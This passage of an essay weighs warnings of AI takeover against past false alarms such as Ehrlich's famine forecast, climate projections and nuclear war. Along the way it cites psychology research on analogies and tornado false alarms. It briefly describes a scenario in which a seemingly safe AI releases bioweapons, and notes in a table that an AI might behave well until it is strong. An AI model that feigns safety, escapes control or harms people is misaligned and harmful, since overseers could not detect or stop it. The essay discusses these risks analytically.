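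Pinker gave a fuller answer in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay begins with one ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI that had seemed safe releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, reports that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker also regards an AI's dependence on chips and electricity made by people as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people themselves to hand over control of that supply.

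Robbins observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. They disagree about extinction, and particularly about whether people will stay in charge of the factories and power stations, and Y2K does not help to settle that disagreement.

### Forecasts that are also plans

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the people who warn about AI as the latest of many groups to predict the end of the world, and thinks they differ from the others mainly in their use of computers. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that World3 backed up Ehrlich's rough arithmetic with charts and numbers, and that AI forecasters do the same for their own fears. He is more sympathetic to climate activists but thinks they use simulations in a similar way.

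He takes one objection to such models from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, who calls them "technologies of hubris". She objects that putting numbers on a choice makes it look technical, so only experts get a say, even when the decision affects everyone. Another objection comes from the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that scientists can always ask for one more experiment if they want to disagree, so their forecasts never settle a political dispute.

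These warnings about how people use models are reasonable, but they apply equally to accurate and inaccurate models. They would fit the climate projections that Hausfather's team tested as well as they fit Ehrlich's famine forecast. Telling accurate models from inaccurate ones requires comparing their forecasts with what happened.

Recht then calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". The milestones in *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies have trillions of dollars to spend on reaching them. This sets AI apart from the earlier cases, since neither Ehrlich nor climate modellers were working to bring about what they predicted.

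Recht offers this as a reason not to be impressed when the forecasts come true. But a well-funded plan is better evidence of what will happen than a trend that nobody controls. Companies often miss their dates, as Altman did with AI agents in 2025, but by Todd's count their leaders have been only slightly too optimistic.

The plans are for more capable AI, not for a catastrophe. Recht writes that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". That goes much too far, since Amodei and Altman have asked for slower development and no company gains from losing control of its own product. Recht's observation is good evidence that powerful AI is near, but very little evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

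It also means that people could stop the trend by withdrawing the money, whereas nobody could stop the monsoon. But warning of a danger can also bring it closer. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Altman, Musk and Amodei to build the laboratories now leading the field. If so, his warnings had an effect that the lists of false alarms don't allow for.

### How alike the cases are

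The table compares the AI warning with the three alarms that these writers mention most.

| Feature | Mass famine | Global warming | Nuclear war | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | Population outgrows the harvest | Carbon dioxide traps heat | Missiles destroy cities | AI pursues unintended goals and people can't stop it |
| Quality of models | Simple arithmetic with a bad assumption about yields | Tested physics, yearly measurements | Blast well measured, effects on climate disputed | Good data on capability, no tested theory of control |
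| Who warns | Biologists, farming experts, campaigners | Climate scientists, campaigners | Physicists, politicians, campaigners | AI researchers, campaigners, company heads |
| What they may gain | Fame, book sales, donations | Grants, influence, donations | Influence, donations | Attention, investment, rules that hurt rivals |
| Speed | Months to years | Decades | Under an hour | Disputed, from days to decades |
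| Room to adapt | Large | Large for some harms, small for others | Small once a war starts | Little if the loss of control is permanent |
| Early testing | Every harvest | Every year's temperature | Single weapons, never a whole war | Tests and incidents, but an AI might behave well until it is strong |

The AI alarm resembles the famine alarm in that a vital part of the argument is untested. But it is closer to nuclear war in its speed and in how little room it leaves to adapt, at least in the versions people fear most. This matters to the past-alarms argument because farmers had years to respond to rising food prices, while a sudden takeover would leave people no such time. If AI progress turns out to be slow and visible, as LeCun expects, the famine comparison fits much better.

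Critics argue most about what the people raising the alarm have to gain. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge, which are that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, that they are distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism, and that they want rules only a few large companies could meet. He thinks all three are false and would be incredibly dumb business plans.

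His view gets some support from an unexpected source, Donald Trump. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He was mocking their business sense, but a warning that could cost the speaker a fortune is more believable than one that earns money. This doesn't rule out self-interest, because a rule that hurts a leading company can hurt its smaller rivals more.

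Many people doubt the warning for simpler reasons. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why protesters against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction. The audience laughed. Wennerberg thinks the fears are sincere but badly expressed, and complains that Hubinger mentioned the possible end of humanity as if it were a fun fact.

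### "Hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also suggested that the people asking for guardrails had warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax. ABC News reports that he phoned Jensen Huang during a live interview that day and that the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

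This could be read as climate denial applied to a new subject, and Trump had made a very similar argument about the climate in May. In his post about RCP8.5, he also wrote that Democrats had spent 15 years promising that climate change would "destroy the Planet", and he dismissed it all as "Climate Alarmism nonsense", Fox News reported. In May and again in September, he used the most extreme version of a warning to dismiss everything else the same people had said.

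But Trump uses "hoax" for much more than climate change. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and that he has also applied the word to the Epstein files and the rising cost of living. On this reading, he is mainly responding to experts who tell him no. Both readings are plausible, and on either one the comparison with climate came from a political habit rather than a study of past alarms.

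The word "hoax" also changes the claim, because a hoax is a deliberate deception, while a false alarm can be an honest mistake. Amodei's long history of worrying about AI is good evidence against a hoax, even if his worries prove groundless. Trump has since softened his position. According to Reuters, he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

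Some of Trump's allies go further and describe the warnings as an organised campaign. David Sacks, his AI adviser, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups are spreading this story because they want AI left unregulated. He accepts that there are well-funded groups on the other side too, which would make funding a poor guide to which side is right.

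### Hassabis and the cost of delay

Other people draw the opposite lesson from climate. In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and was now living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. He suggested starting with something like the IPCC.

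Hassabis treats climate change as a real danger that governments acted on too late, and Trump treats it as a fraud. The temperature record supports Hassabis. But his comparison depends on AI being dangerous too. The history of carbon emissions cannot show that it is, just as Rutherford's mistake cannot show that superhuman AI is near.

The comparison is more useful for explaining why governments delay. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole burden, while the benefit is spread over the world and mostly comes later, so each country would prefer others to go first. The same problem affects any agreement to slow AI down. Trump's objection that only China would be happy with American restraint is an example. The similarity holds however large the danger is, because countries that merely believed in it would still face the problem.

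The IPCC, Hassabis's chosen model, is not very encouraging. Governments founded it in 1988, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The ozone treaty worked much faster, partly because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, which should make an agreement easier to check, but they have no substitute to sell.

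### Experiments on analogies

These comparisons may change people's minds regardless of their worth as evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the comparison with Ehrlich, or with climate, changes people's opinion of AI, but psychologists have tested similar kinds of persuasion.

In 1981 Thomas Gilovich gave politics students at Stanford an imaginary crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy. One version included reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and the other included reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. These details had no bearing on what the country should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a tougher response. The two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war.

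In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky measured this sort of effect in a larger experiment, asking 485 people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. Among those who read a description of crime as a "beast", 74% suggested enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of those who read a description of it as a "virus". Only about 3% of participants mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

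That is a difference of 18 percentage points from a change of wording, but the result did not hold up well. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments, added a version with no metaphor, and found no effect on people's choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later defended their result with new experiments. A 2002 review by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, which pooled earlier research on metaphor and persuasion, found an average correlation of only 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. This is a small effect, equivalent to a shift in opinion of about a seventh of a standard deviation.

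Reminders that experts have changed their forecasts may matter more. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five experiments on COVID-19 with over 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in scientific projections could raise support for policies based on them, but news that the projections had changed could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science. These experiments are the nearest experimental parallel to citing Ehrlich's failed forecasts in arguments about AI, though they tested reversals in the same field as the new forecasts, and Ehrlich did not work on AI.

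In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments that bear directly on Pinker's argument that exotic dangers distract people from real ones. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the immediate harms still worried them more. The experiments measured people's worry after they had read only a few headlines, so they can't rule out that years of such headlines could draw governments' attention away from immediate harms.

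This research only partly supports the view that comparisons with past alarms are mainly rhetorical. Gilovich's students responded to a likeness that contained no information, so an audience finding a comparison convincing is no evidence that the comparison is sound. But the average effects are small, so Hassabis's remark about climate and a newsletter about Ehrlich probably change few minds that were not already inclined to agree.

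### Experiments on false alarms

A stronger claim, based on the fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that each false alarm weakens the response to the next one. In laboratory experiments described in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned people that they would get an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he repeated the warning, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the tornado's strength and other differences. The effect is large, but the study was observational, and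 places with many false alarms may differ in ways it did not adjust for.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether they would take shelter. Respondents did not know their local rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had similarly found that evacuating unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 had little effect on whether people left for Hurricane Fran two months later.

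Unlike AI warnings, tornado warnings all come from one weather service, concern one kind of danger and are proved right or wrong within an hour. If people barely keep track of false alarms even under those conditions, Ehrlich's mistakes alone probably haven't made them ignore Hinton. Repeated warnings about AI from the same people could still have that effect, particularly if they give dates that pass without the predicted harm.

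In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, with a heavy penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. Those whose computer adviser gave many false alarms followed its advice less and made worse decisions. Making the adviser slightly less cautious helped little, but participants who were also told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. If this carries over to AI, a forecaster who says "10%" and explains the figure will keep people's trust better than one who predicts the end of the world without giving a probability, even though Mueller is right that the 10% is much harder to prove wrong.
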